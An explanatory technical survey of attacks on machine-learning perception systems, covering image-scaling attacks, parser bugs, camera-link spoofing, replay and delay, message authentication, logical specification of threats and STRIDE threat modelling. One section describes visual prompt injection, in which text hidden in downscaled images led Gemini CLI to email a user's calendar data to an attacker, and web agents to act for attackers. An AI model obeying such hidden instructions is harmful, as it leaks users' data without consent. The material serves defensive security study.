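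Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the weakness to aliasing, the same effect that makes a converter record a 47 kHz tone as 1 kHz. Most scaling methods blend several neighbouring pixels into each output pixel. If a method blends σ pixels in each direction and shrinks the picture by a factor of β in each direction, the share of pixels that it reads is at most:

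r ≤ σ²/β².

When an image is shrunk tenfold in each dimension (β = 10), nearest-neighbour scaling, with a kernel width σ of 1, reads 1% of the original pixels. The bilinear method (σ = 2) reads up to 4%, and the bicubic method (σ = 4) up to 16%. Of the three software libraries examined, OpenCV and TensorFlow used these fixed widths, while Pillow widened σ along with β for every method except nearest-neighbour.

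In a study with 36 people, participants missed most of the hidden pictures when the attack targeted OpenCV or TensorFlow and β was above 5. They always noticed attacks on Pillow's bilinear or bicubic method, because the attacker had to change so many pixels.

An image-scaling attack requires exact control of single pixels, so a sticker on a road sign can't carry it out. *Adversarial camera stickers* notes that even a sticker on the lens produces only blurry dots. The attacker has to submit an image file or alter the photograph after the camera has taken it. Xiao, Chen and colleagues suggested that systems with fixed-format sensors could reject any image that isn't already the classifier's input size, but many of these systems shrink their images too. Nvidia's sample self-driving models took inputs of 200 by 66 pixels, while the cameras it recommended produced images between 320 by 240 and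 1,928 by 1,208. Nearest-neighbour scaling would use about 0.6% of the pixels in the largest of these images.

An attacker with access to a link inside the car can send a different photograph. Hiding the false sign in a normal-looking photograph therefore helps this attacker only if someone might check the full-size recording.

### Hidden instructions in deployed assistants

In an August 2020 press release from TU Braunschweig, Konrad Rieck, one of Quiring's co-authors, said that nobody had yet reported a real attack of this kind. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes successful tests of the attack on several versions of Google's Gemini, on Google Assistant and on Genspark, an AI agent.

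These products use vision-language models, so the hidden picture contained a written instruction. In one test, a user gave a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, a command-line tool. When the tool shrank the picture, the text appeared, and the model followed it by sending the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. The model could do this because the tool's connection to an automation service approved every action by default, without asking the user.

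Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them. If a product must shrink images, it should show users exactly what the model receives. In its view, the strongest protection is to require confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. These measures suit a person who uploads one picture at a time, but nobody can preview every frame from a drone's camera or approve every turn the drone makes.

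Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, automated the attack by adjusting each picture according to the model's responses. Their two search methods succeeded in 87 and 91 of 100 trials against Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tested only one model and 20 images, with no human viewers. The average distances they report correspond to typical changes of about 18 to 22 on the 0-to-255 scale, which many people would probably notice in a smooth part of a picture, although they call the changes imperceptible.

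### Safe scaling and its limits

Area scaling removes most of the attacker's control by averaging every pixel in a block. In the 1,000-pixel example, each output pixel is the average of 100 pixels, so changing one of them by 200 changes the result by only 2. Quiring and colleagues found that the remaining traces of the attack were too weak to produce the attacker's label, though they sometimes stopped the classifier from giving the correct one.

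They also designed a filter that replaces each pixel the scaling method will read with the median of its neighbours. To control that median, an attacker has to change about half of the neighbouring pixels, which leaves visible marks. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) found that simpler smoothing completely stopped the basic attack and reduced performance by only a couple of percent.

These defences assume that the attacker has to replace the whole picture. Changing each pixel value by 2 can't make a sheep look like a wolf to a person, but it may be enough to fool a fragile classifier. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* exploited the scaling method and the classifier together, and found that most existing scaling defences were ineffective against the combined attack. According to *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), detectors that analyse an image's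 frequencies worked best against ordinary attacks but failed once the attacker took the detector into account, while detectors that analyse the pixels directly remained robust.

A newer attack uses the shapes of letters rather than single pixels. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to work letters into busy textures such as leaves or woven cloth. The letters become easier to read when the picture shrinks. The attack counted as a success when a model missed the text at 512 by 512 pixels but reported it in the smaller version. At 64 by 64 pixels, it succeeded in 58.75% of cases on average across four commercial models. The rate fell to 17.68% at 128 by 128 and 5.6% at 336 by 336, so the attack mainly threatens systems that shrink images severely. Reading the text also rarely led to harm,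 as two web-browsing agents took actions that served the attacker in about 4% of cases, compared with about 2% in baseline tests.

Averaging doesn't help here because it preserves large shapes. In a separate test, area scaling lowered the attack's success rate only from 68% to 67%. Zhao and colleagues got better results with a detector that compares the text in the original image with the text in nine shrunken versions. It cut the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15% against an attacker who had adapted to it once. It rejected none of the 70 clean images in the first test or the 40 in the second, but it has to read every image ten times, which may be too slow for a moving car.

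### Bugs in parsers and image libraries

Software often has to decode a compressed file, such as a JPEG, before it can shrink a photograph. The parser, the code that decodes the file, can have bugs. Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Summoning Demons*, looked for bugs that make a machine-learning program give a wrong answer without crashing. They started with a portrait in which OpenCV found a face. A testing tool then altered the file repeatedly, and they modified the program so that the tool would record any version in which OpenCV missed the face.

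The tool generated 10.1 million versions before it produced a valid JPEG that Google Photos displayed properly but OpenCV only partly decoded. OpenCV then found no face in the damaged picture. The attack required no knowledge of the face detector, and making the detector more robust to small changes wouldn't prevent it.

Many of the altered files crashed OpenCV instead. Stevens and colleagues tried a simple form of input validation that first opens each file with a different library and rejects any file that library can't open. Only 7 of 3,197 crash-causing images passed this check. The misread portrait also passed, because its file was valid. A system could catch such a file by decoding it with two libraries and comparing the results, but it would have to decode every file twice.

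Another bug let an attacker change data that he hadn't supplied. When opened in Malheur, a program that sorts malware into families, a corrupted archive could overwrite the stored features of other files. The researchers demonstrated this with a standard memory protection switched off, so a real attacker would also have had to defeat that protection.

In all, they found seven bugs in four pieces of software. Three received entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities because they allowed crashes or let an attacker run code. Bugs that only caused wrong outputs received no entries, and maintainers said they wouldn't fix many of them. Serious memory bugs still turn up in this kind of software. In 2025, Trail of Bits disclosed one in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, which passes inputs to trained models and returns their outputs.

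### Fake stop signs on a car's camera link

An attacker on a link doesn't need a bug in the image software. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2018) considered an attacker who intercepts live video and adds small perturbations to it, so that the classifier mislabels one chosen kind of action but still recognises the others. The bounded-perturbation model describes this attacker fairly literally, but other attackers, such as car thieves, can make more obvious changes.

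Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, considered a thief who wants to make a car stop gently in order to steal it or its cargo. The thief has already exploited a software flaw to take over one of the car's small computers, which shares an Ethernet network with the camera. In their test car, the camera sent each frame as 265 packets, most of which contained a few rows of uncompressed pixels. The link had no cryptographic protection.

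Peri and Wool's attack tool could replace a whole frame by telling the camera to stop, sending prepared images and starting the camera again. It could also leave the camera running and send false packets for part of a frame before the genuine ones arrived. A stop sign needed about 135 of the frame's 1,216 rows, and a red light only 65. In the stealthiest version, the tool copied a stripe of the previous frame, pasted just the sign into it and sent the result. A sign detector running on the received video found the false signs and lights. Peri and Wool inferred that the car would stop, but didn't test whether it braked.

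They then tried defences that work with existing cameras. Checking frame numbers and timestamps exposed careless attackers, but an attacker who watches the stream can copy the right values. Comparing the colours of successive frames exposed most full-frame replacements, but did no better than guessing against small patches in a public collection of driving videos.

A more active defence randomly changes the width of each frame by a few pixels. If the attacker's rows have the wrong width, the pasted sign spreads out diagonally and changes colour, and the detector no longer recognises it. With only two possible widths, the attacker has an even chance of guessing the width of one frame. To stop the car, the sign must stay visible for at least 2.58 seconds, or 52 consecutive frames at 20 frames per second. Peri and Wool calculated that an attacker would need about 15 million years on average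 to guess that many widths in a row. In their road tests, the best attack displayed a stop sign for 0.2 seconds, with a success probability of 0.2%.

The calculation assumes that the attacker can't learn each frame's width and rebuild his packets in time. The packet that opens each frame contains the width, so the defence depends on how fast his equipment is. PyCRA, a defence for active sensors, had the same weakness.

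### Replayed and delayed data

Genuine data can mislead a car if it arrives at the wrong time. An attacker might replay a recording of an empty road while a pedestrian is crossing, much as Stuxnet replayed normal readings to plant operators. The camera protocol in Peri and Wool's car numbers its frames, but it doesn't require receivers to check the numbers. The camera maker's software didn't check them by default, but another common package raised an error when old frames arrived.

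An attacker can also cause errors by delaying sensor data, without changing its contents or knowing what is in the scene. A car that combines a camera with a lidar uses timestamps to pair readings from the same moment. If an attacker holds back one sensor's data, the car may combine readings from different moments. If the lidar scans ten times a second and another vehicle is approaching at 60 km/h, a delay of one scan puts the vehicle 1.7 metres from where the camera places it. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a one-frame delay in the lidar data lowered a standard object-detection score by up to 88.5%, and a three-frame delay in the camera data lowered tracking accuracy by 73%.

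### Network access or roadside equipment

A link attacker has to do most of his work before the car moves, because he needs to find a flaw in a networked computer and understand the camera's protocol. After that, he can insert an image of any sign on any road. Daylight doesn't affect the inserted image, whereas the projector attack on a stop sign failed at noon. Peri and Wool add that cars of the same model may share camera settings, so the same preparation could work on many cars. They also consider their attack easier than sending commands to the brakes and engine, because those usually sit behind a protective gateway and the attacker would have to coordinate several systems to stop the car safely. The car's own software handles that coordination when it responds to a false stop sign.

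Gilmer and colleagues' objection still applies, because a thief who can stand at the roadside could hold up a real stop sign. The network attack makes sense for someone who wants to act from a distance, target many cars, or leave no evidence on the road.

### What a valid signature proves

Cryptography can secure a link without relying on the attacker's equipment being slow. Suppose the camera and the receiver share a secret key *k*. For each photograph *m*, the camera computes a message authentication code from the key, the photograph and a counter *n* that rises with every frame:

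t = MAC(k, n, m).

The receiver repeats the calculation with the *n* and *m* it received, and rejects the frame if the codes differ or if *n* isn't higher than the last number it accepted. Without the key, an attacker can't produce a valid code for an altered photograph or for an old one with a new number. Peri and Wool note that AUTOSAR, a standard for vehicle software, includes such a mechanism. A digital signature gives the same protection with a private key that only the sender has, so the receiver can't forge messages either.

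A counter doesn't detect delay, because a late frame still has the next number in the sequence. To make delay detectable, the camera has to include the time of capture in the code, and the camera's and receiver's clocks have to agree. Even then, the receiver can only discard the late frame and continue without it.

The table compares the main defences. "Signing" covers both kinds of code.

| Attack | Signing | Freshness check | Safe scaling | Input validation |
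|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden picture in a submitted file | No, if the attacker is an accepted sender | No | Stops the basic attack, but not text hidden in large shapes | Can limit image size |
| File that triggers a parser bug | No, if the attacker is an accepted sender | No | No | Stops most malformed files, but not valid ones that the parser misreads |
| Frame replaced or altered on the link | Yes | Only if the attacker copies the numbers or times carelessly | No | Only crude changes |
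| Old frame replayed | Not alone | Yes, if the code covers the counter | No | No |
| Frame delayed | Not alone | Detects it, but can't restore the data | No | No |
| False signal sent to the sensor | No | No | No | Only implausible readings |

Signing also has to start before the first link an attacker can reach. If only the cropping software signs its output, an attacker on the camera's link can change the photograph before it reaches the software. The software will then crop the altered photograph and attach a valid code to the result.

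Even when the camera itself signs every photograph, a valid code shows only which device sent the reading, provided that nobody has stolen the key. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen write that "there is no way to authenticate the measurement itself". The camera computes a code for *m = s(w, z)* whatever the attacker's signal *z* is, so a blinded camera signs white photographs and a sensor with a planted fault signs false temperatures.

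The receiver needs other evidence, such as a map or a second sensor, to check whether a reading is true, and signing makes that evidence harder to fake. In the water tank from the previous section, an attacker who disturbs the level sensor with a physical signal also has to falsify the inflow meter's readings to keep the two consistent. If both devices sign their readings, the attacker has to steal a key, take over a device, or physically reach the inflow meter as well.

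## Writing the adversarial-example threat as a property of an architecture model

The attacks in the previous sections came from experiments on real cameras, lidars and networks. An engineer still designing a system can test only an architecture model, which describes the planned components and the connectors between them. In *Towards logical specification of adversarial examples in machine learning*, presented at the security conference TrustCom in 2022, Marwa Zeroual, Brahim Hamid, Morayo Adedjouma and Jason Jaskolka propose a way to find the threat at this stage. The engineer expresses in logic a property that the model should have. If the model violates it, the threat is present.

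A requirement in ordinary English, such as "nobody may alter the inputs", doesn't specify which link it covers or what an input should match to count as unaltered. To write it as a formula, the engineer has to specify both, and a computer can then check the formula.

### First-order and modal logic

First-order logic describes objects and the relations between them. In an architecture model, the objects are components, connectors and messages. A predicate is a statement with blanks that becomes true or false once the blanks are filled in. For example, *Sends(a, k, x)* means "component *a* puts message *x* on connector *k*". The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". So ∀k ∃a ∃x *Sends(a, k, x)* means that every connector carries at least one message. An "if … then" statement is false only when its first half is true and its second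 half is false.

Such a formula describes a single state of affairs, but security depends on everything that could happen. Modal logic adds two operators for this, □ for "necessarily" and ◇ for "possibly", which logicians explain with possible worlds. Here, a world is one complete possible run of the system, including what the camera photographs, which messages travel and what the attacker does. The formula □φ is true if φ holds in every world the model allows, and ◇φ is true if φ holds in at least one. An attack is therefore possible exactly when the system does not necessarily avoid it.

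A Kripke model consists of a set of worlds and a rule that determines which worlds are possible from each one. *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2019) uses a Kripke model to describe a classifier, and expresses the classifier's accuracy, robustness and fairness in a modal logic of knowledge. Zeroual and her co-authors apply first-order and modal logic to the system around the classifier.

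### The property and its violation

The TrustCom paper illustrates its method with a classifier in a recommendation system. The formulas below are a reconstruction based on the paper's definition of an adversarial example as a maliciously modified input. The predicates were chosen for this explanation, and the video service is a made-up recommendation system.

The service's web server sends a viewer's record over a link to a classifier, which labels it with the genre to recommend. The reconstruction needs two predicates and a function:

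- ***Sent(e, x)*:** in request *e*, the web server sends record *x*.
- ***Received(e, x′)*:** in request *e*, the classifier receives record *x′*.
- ***f(x)*:** the label that the classifier gives to record *x*.

The property is:

□ ∀e ∀x ∀x′ [ Sent(e, x) ∧ Received(e, x′) → f(x′) = f(x) ].

In words, whatever happens, the record that arrives gets the same label as the record that left. The threat is the negation of this formula:

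◇ ∃e ∃x ∃x′ [ Sent(e, x) ∧ Received(e, x′) ∧ f(x′) ≠ f(x) ].

Suppose the server sends a record of 120 minutes of cooking programmes and 115 minutes of sport, and the classifier recommends whichever genre has more minutes. If an attacker on the link changes 115 to 125, the label changes from "cooking" to "sport", and this one run is enough to violate the property.

At the design stage, however, nobody has trained the classifier, so *f* is unknown. The engineer can only demand that the property hold for every *f* that the developers might end up with. If *x′* always equals *x*, the two labels agree whatever *f* is. If the model allows even one run in which *x′* differs from *x*, some possible classifier gives the two records different labels. With *f* unknown, the property therefore reduces to:

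□ ∀e ∀x ∀x′ [ Sent(e, x) ∧ Received(e, x′) → x′ = x ].

This is the ordinary property of integrity. Zeroual's (2024) doctoral thesis at the University of Toulouse, *Assurer la sécurité de l'architecture logicielle en utilisant des modèles d'argumentation*, describes almost the same check for tampering, which verifies that the message received is the message sent. So before training, this logic can't distinguish an adversarial example from any other altered message. It also flags a link on which an attacker could make only harmless changes.

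A property of the trained network can make that distinction. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) treats the network as the system, the attacker as its environment and robustness as the specification the network must meet. But an analyst can check this property only after *f* has been trained, and the result doesn't show how an attacker would reach the network's input.

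Other researchers write the threat itself as a formula. In *Threat Repair with Optimization Modulo Theories* (2022), a rule describes a dangerous arrangement of elements, connectors and paths, and the threat is present when the rule is true of the model. Since one formula is the negation of the other, both conventions can find the same threats. Anyone reading a tool's output has to know which convention it uses, because "true" means the threat is absent in Zeroual's convention and present in the other.

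### Searching for a counterexample

Alloy is a modelling language with a free analyser that can check the property. The engineer declares the kinds of object in the system, states facts about them and asserts the property. The analyser then looks for a counterexample, a small concrete case that satisfies all the facts but violates the property.

Two papers from 2014 already used Alloy to analyse architectures. *In my Wish List, an Automated Tool for Fail-Secure Design Analysis* modelled a fictitious encryption device with two encryptors and a comparator. Any of these parts could fail, but the device still had to avoid directly outputting its key or the original message. *Formal Safety and Security Assessment of an Avionic Architecture with Alloy* checked safety and security objectives together on an aircraft system.

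*From What to How* (2025), a survey of formalised security properties, describes a method in which the developer responds to each counterexample by adding a security policy that enforces the violated property. Zeroual lists a 2024 paper by the TrustCom authors that uses a similar method for neural network architectures. They write security objectives in first-order and modal logic, translate the model into Alloy and propose the requirements needed to meet the objectives.

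Alloy searches only among cases up to a size that the engineer sets. If it finds no counterexample, a larger one may still exist.

### The speed-limit car with a trusted and an untrusted camera

In the car, comparing what the camera sent with what the classifier received would miss a camera that sends a false photograph. The property has to start from the scene instead. Let *s(w, 0)* be the photograph that the camera takes of scene *w* when nobody sends it a signal. The classifier should receive the input that the software builds from that photograph:

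□ ∀w ∀x′ [ Scene(w) ∧ Received(x′) → x′ = b(s(w, 0)) ].

Suppose the cropping software works properly and both links carry message authentication codes, so the facts in the model rule out altered data on the links. An engineer who also trusts the camera adds the fact that the signal *z* is always absent. Each step then follows from the one before, so the analyser finds no counterexample. Without that fact, the analyser returns a run like the one in the right-hand column.

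| Step | Trusted camera | Untrusted camera |
|---|---|---|
| Scene *w* | "Limit 50" sign | "Limit 50" sign |
| Signal *z* | Absent, by assumption | Present |
| Photograph *m* | Shows 50 | Shows something else |
| Code on the camera's link | Valid | Valid |
| Built input *x* | Crop of the true photograph | Crop of the false photograph |
| Code on the last link | Valid | Valid |
| Property | Holds | Violated |

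The engineer reads down the right-hand column to the first wrong value, which is the photograph. Both codes are valid, so a third code wouldn't help. The car needs protection at the camera, such as a filter, or separate evidence about the speed limit, such as a map. The counterexample also shows that the clean result in the middle column depended on the engineer's assumption that nobody would shine a light into the lens.

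A very small version of this model has two scenes, three possible photographs ("50", "120" and plain white) and a signal that is on or off. A camera in this model is any rule that assigns a photograph to each of the four combinations of scene and signal, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible cameras. The signal makes no difference in 3² = 9 of them. If the cropping software keeps the three photographs distinct, the other 72 violate the property, and the analyser has to find only one of them to show that the property fails.

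The 72 cases out of 81 are not an 89% probability, because the model contains no optics. It allows both a lamp that whitens the photograph and a lamp that turns a 50 into a clear 120, without distinguishing how achievable each is. Experiments are needed to find out which false photographs a real attacker can produce. The reachable-set condition is whether those photographs mislead the classifier.

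The engineer can add experimental findings to the model, for example that a signal either changes nothing or turns the photograph white. She can then weaken the property to require that the classifier receive either the correct input or a white one, which it labels "camera fault". The weaker property then holds even for an untrusted camera, provided the finding is true. Man and colleagues used a projector and lens flare to lay a pattern over a real stop sign, an attack that a model allowing only white photographs would have excluded.

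### Seven components and seven connectors

Zeroual's thesis contains a reference architecture, a general plan for systems that use machine learning, which it adapts from the TrustCom paper. It has seven components and seven connectors, named DataFlow1 to DataFlow7, in two chains that both start from raw data and meet at the machine-learning component:

- **Training.** Raw data from the world goes to a data-collection process, then to a stored data set, then to a training process, which supplies the trained model to the machine-learning component. DataFlow1 to DataFlow4 link these steps.
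- **Use.** Raw data goes to an input sender (DataFlow6), which queries the machine-learning component (DataFlow7). That component passes its result to an output receiver (DataFlow5).

In the car, the road is the raw data, the camera and cropping software form the input sender, the classifier is the machine-learning component, and the controller is the output receiver.

The thesis then lists the threats to each kind of part. The ordinary ones come from STRIDE, Microsoft's list of threat types, which the next section covers.

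| Part | Ordinary threats | Threats specific to machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service | Model extraction, data extraction, adversarial examples |
| Connector | Information disclosure, tampering, denial of service | None listed |

The table lists adversarial examples only in the row for components. This is reasonable because the classifier gives the wrong label, but the attacker may never touch the classifier. If he changes a few pixels on DataFlow7, his action falls under tampering with a connector, although it produces an adversarial example at a component. The event then belongs in two cells, one for where the attacker acts and one for where the error occurs.

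This can cause trouble when a company gives each row to a different team. The connector team adds authentication codes, which stop adversarial inputs created on a link but not those caused by a sticker on the sign. The classifier team trains the classifier to tolerate small changes, which doesn't help if someone on the link swaps the whole image. Each team could reasonably believe that the other has handled adversarial examples. Tracing the property along the whole path from scene to classifier avoids this gap, because a counterexample shows every step.

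In a sensor-fed system, DataFlow6 represents the light between the road sign and the lens, so aiming a lamp at the camera is tampering with DataFlow6. The thesis assigns every connector the same three protective mechanisms, one for each threat. The mechanism against tampering could be an authentication code for DataFlow7, but for DataFlow6 it would have to be something like shielding or a second sensor.

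The thesis leaves the choice open because its eleven mechanisms are only numbered placeholders at this stage. Zeroual knew of no secure reference architecture for machine-learning systems, or security patterns against the threats specific to them. A security pattern is a reusable solution to a common security problem, such as an authenticator that checks who is asking for access. Zeroual could take concrete patterns for industrial control systems from a published catalogue, but for adversarial examples had to write in a mechanism, "SM.8", without specifying how it would work.

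### A drone that avoids collisions

The thesis applies the plan to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its neural network takes five numbers: the distance and angle to another aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network outputs one of five recommendations: do nothing, turn weakly left or right, or turn strongly left or right. Sensors send data to a processor, the processor feeds a planning component that contains the network, and the planning component directs an actuator. Three connectors, connect1 to connect3, join these four parts in order.

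In the thesis's attack scenario, two drones approach each other. The network normally advises a left turn to avoid a collision and then a right turn to return to course. If nobody has verified the network, it may wrongly advise turning right first at certain angles of approach. An attacker who knows of such an angle flies his drone in at that angle and causes a crash.

Nobody has falsified anything here. The sensors measure the angle correctly, the connectors deliver it correctly, and the integrity property holds at every step. The attacker has changed the scene, as he would with a sticker on a road sign. To detect this threat, the engineer needs a different property, one that includes the trained network:

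□ ∀w [ Scene(w) → f(b(s(w, 0))) = g(w) ],

where *g(w)* is the correct advice for scene *w*. This formula is again a reconstruction. The thesis's requirement on adversarial examples tells the system to prevent attackers from injecting falsified inputs into the planning component. Read literally, that requirement doesn't cover the thesis's own scenario, because the attacker's angle is real.

The drone's other requirements show how a gap can arise on a connector. Zeroual assigns the integrity requirement, that sensor information be genuine and unaltered, to the sensors and to connect1. The confidentiality requirement covers all three connectors, but no integrity requirement covers connect2, which carries the processed data to the network.

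Suppose an attacker on connect2 reports an aircraft on the left as being on the right. Even a flawless network then gives the correct advice for an aircraft on the right and turns the drone left, towards the real one. Verifying the network more thoroughly wouldn't prevent this. Proving the integrity requirement as assigned wouldn't reveal the problem either, but checking integrity along the whole path would produce this attack as a counterexample.

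### Turning the results into a security case

A security case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably secure for a particular use. Some industries require one for certification. Zeroual builds hers from a standard set of elements. Goals are claims, strategies divide a claim into smaller ones, and solutions point to evidence. Other elements record context, assumptions and justifications.

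The top claim in the drone's case is that its software architecture is secure at level 6 of a seven-level scale for security evaluations. The argument then divides this claim by requirement:

| Requirement | Method | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity, availability, confidentiality and authentic components | Theorem proving | Rodin |
| Protection from adversarial examples | Interval analysis | ReluVal |
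| Protection from attackers who try to copy the network | Monitoring | VarDetect |

Interval analysis is a kind of formal verification that feeds ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a tiny network advises "left" when the score 3*a* − *b* is positive and "right" otherwise. If *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0 and 1, the score lies between 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2 and 3 × 0.6 − 0 = 1.8, so no input in these ranges can make the network advise "right". If *b* can reach 1.5, the lowest score falls to −0.3, and the network could wrongly advise "right".

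In a real network, each input affects the output through many paths, which simple interval arithmetic treats as independent. For *x* − *x* with *x* between 0 and 1, it gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. The analysis can therefore raise a false alarm, but if the whole computed output range is safe, the output is safe for every input in the input range.

The method suits the drone's attack scenario because angles, speeds and distances have natural limits, and an analyst can cover every angle from which an attacker might approach. It suits the car less well because giving each of the crop's 12,288 colour values a range of ±8 restores the bounded-perturbation model, which doesn't describe stickers or lamps.

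The thesis's template also allows an argument from testing, which the drone's case doesn't use. Such an argument has to show that the network passed its tests and that the tests were sufficient for the system's operating conditions. It also assumes that the test platform represents the real system well enough. A drone that gives correct advice at a thousand test angles may still fail at an angle between two of them, whereas interval analysis covers the angles in between. The advantage of testing is that it doesn't require writing the requirement as a formula, which is often hard for machine learning.

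For the same reason, the thesis uses monitoring to detect attackers who try to copy the network by sending it many queries. The argument depends on showing that the monitoring policy is well defined, doesn't slow the system and detects such queries. Unlike the other two methods, monitoring works while the system is running. It can alert an operator that an attack has begun, but it doesn't show in advance that the attack would fail.

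The drone's security case shows how to assemble such an argument but doesn't establish that the drone is secure, because its evidence entries are placeholder file paths. It also assumes that the tools are correct and, more importantly, that the engineers have identified all the security requirements. In the template for industrial control systems, a threat analysis supports the claim about requirements. Zeroual replaced that claim with an assumption in the machine-learning template because the STRIDE categories don't include the threats specific to machine learning. According to the thesis, existing tools for security cases mostly check whether an argument is complete in form and give little help in judging whether its reasoning is sound.

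### Proofs that don't depend on a size limit

Later work by the same research groups in Toulouse and Ottawa addresses Alloy's size limit. Thierry (2025), in *Modélisation formelle d'architectures sécurisées dans une perspective positive à l'aide d'Event-B*, models components, their ports and the connectors between them in Event-B. In this language, an engineer describes a system as a state and the events that change it, then proves that no event can break a stated property. Such a proof can cover any number of components and messages.

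The model also specifies whether connectors store messages, whether they deliver them in order and whether sender and receiver have to act together. A model with only "sent" and "received" lacks these details, so it can't represent attacks such as holding back a lidar scan.

Thierry tests the method on a college library's web application and a gateway for smart meters, and covers confidentiality, integrity, availability, authenticity and accountability. In the web application, removing a protection between the browser and the website leaves a statement that the tool can't prove automatically. A failed proof is harder to interpret than an Alloy counterexample, because either the property is false or the tool needs human help to prove it. Neither case study includes a classifier, but the integrity property for unknown *f* has the same form in a car as in a web application.

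### Paths without odds and channels that nobody drew

Both kinds of tool give a yes-or-no result. *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (2022) has an explicit rule that a potential threat becomes a threat if an attacker can reach the target hardware along some path. The rule gives the same result whether the path requires a $100 laser or a stolen key and a month of preparation, so an engineer with thirty counterexamples has to rank them by other means.

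The models also cover only the design. A bug that makes a parser misread a valid JPEG can violate the integrity property even if the architecture satisfies it. Zeroual leaves the implementation phase to future work.

A missing connector is more dangerous than a missing cost because the results give no sign of it. The general plan in the thesis includes DataFlow6, the channel from the world to the input sender. The drone's model has no counterpart to DataFlow6, since its three connectors all start at the sensors or later. A search of that model therefore can't return an attack that sends a false signal along that channel, however exposed the sensors are. The thesis does mention false GPS signals, but under the requirement that software components be authentic. Verifying the GPS component's identity doesn't show whether the radio signal it received came from a satellite.

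An engineer who includes one physical channel in the model may still omit others. If the model gives a camera only a connector for incoming light, the analysis will never produce a counterexample in which sound shakes the stabiliser and blurs the photograph. One remedy is to start each sensor with a connector for each of the seven kinds of physical signal that Xiao, Zhu and colleagues list, from acoustic to electrical, and to delete one only for a stated reason. A car with three sensors would begin with 21 connectors. The engineer then records each deletion as an assumption in the security case, where a reviewer who knows that sound can make motion sensors resonate can challenge it.

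## Threat lists, attack graphs and severity scores

An engineer can check only the properties she has thought of, so a standard list of threats can help her find ones she missed. Attack graphs show how an attacker could combine several weaknesses, and severity scores help her decide which weaknesses to fix first.

### Six questions about each part of a diagram

STRIDE, Microsoft's list of threat types for software, takes its name from the initials of six threats. Each can be put as a question:

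- **Spoofing.** Can someone pose as a user or device that the system trusts?
- **Tampering.** Can someone alter data or code?
- **Repudiation.** Can someone do something and later deny it, because nothing recorded the action?
- **Information disclosure.** Can someone read data they shouldn't see?
- **Denial of service.** Can someone stop the system from working when people need it?
- **Elevation of privilege.** Can someone gain rights that nobody gave them?

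The engineer first draws a data-flow diagram, which has symbols for processes, data stores, data flows and external entities (people or things outside the system). Only some questions apply to each symbol. The table matches questions to symbols using the scheme that Jaal and Bahsi adopted for a healthcare system in *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, with examples from the speed-limit car.

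| Symbol | In the car | Questions that apply |
|---|---|---|
| External entity | The road | Spoofing, repudiation |
| Process | Camera, cropping software, classifier, controller | All six |
| Data flow | Light, photograph, crop, label | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
| Data store | The file that holds the trained classifier | Tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service |

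One entity, four processes, four flows and one store make 2 + 24 + 12 + 4 = 42 questions. Trust boundaries reduce the number, because Jaal and Bahsi skip any element that exchanges data only with others inside its own boundary. If the engineer draws a single boundary around the car, only the light crosses it, which leaves her 11 questions about the light, the road and the camera.

The drone's model in the previous section started at its sensors. If the analyst likewise starts her diagram at the camera, nothing crosses the boundary, so she has no questions to ask.

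### Where a sensor attack fits badly

STRIDE has no obvious category for an attack in which someone aims a projector at the lens so that a "limit 50" sign looks like "limit 120". Sensor researchers call this spoofing, but in STRIDE spoofing means faking an identity, and the photograph really does come from the car's own camera. Tampering doesn't fit the camera well either, because its software and memory are unaltered. Only a simple blinding attack clearly fits a category, which is denial of service.

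Tampering with the light is the best match, if the engineer has drawn the light as a data flow. Even then, her diagram has no arrow for a sound that shakes the camera's stabiliser. Ellison, Householder and colleagues (2015), in *Extending AADL for Security Design Assurance of Cyber-Physical Systems*, noticed a similar problem with computer attacks on cars. The attacks they cite created connections that weren't in the original diagram of a cruise-control system, for example through the entertainment system. The remedy from the previous section, a connector for each kind of physical signal, works here too, but it adds three questions per connector.

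The choice of symbol also affects which threats are considered. Jaal and Bahsi criticise an earlier study for drawing its AI model as an external entity, which excludes tampering and information disclosure from the analysis. An engineer who draws a purchased camera as an external entity makes the same mistake.

Analysts also disagree about how to classify adversarial examples. Jaal and Bahsi file them under tampering with the data flow that carries queries to the model. Microsoft's guidance, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), compares a targeted attack to elevation of privilege, because the attacker controls the model's output. It compares an attack that causes a random wrong label to a temporary denial of service. It rates the targeted attack "critical" and the random one "important". This ranking can mislead when applied to a car, because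 a driver whose car misses a stop sign is in equal danger whichever wrong label the classifier gave.

### Lists made for machine learning

Jaal and Bahsi's healthcare system collects readings from three sensors, which measure blood sugar, heart rate and blood oxygen. A phone passes the readings to a hospital system, which queries a trained model. The full diagram has ten processes and 25 data flows, but Jaal and Bahsi looked for threats only in the parts that train, store and run the model. They found 18 threats, eight specific to machine learning and ten conventional.

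That search did not cover the three sensors. One of four experts who reviewed the results suggested adding physical attacks, among other things. Jaal and Bahsi replied that such threats exist in the system but aren't specific to machine learning. A false blood-sugar reading isn't specific to machine learning, but it would still cause the model to give wrong advice. They leave this threat to whoever analyses the rest of the system.

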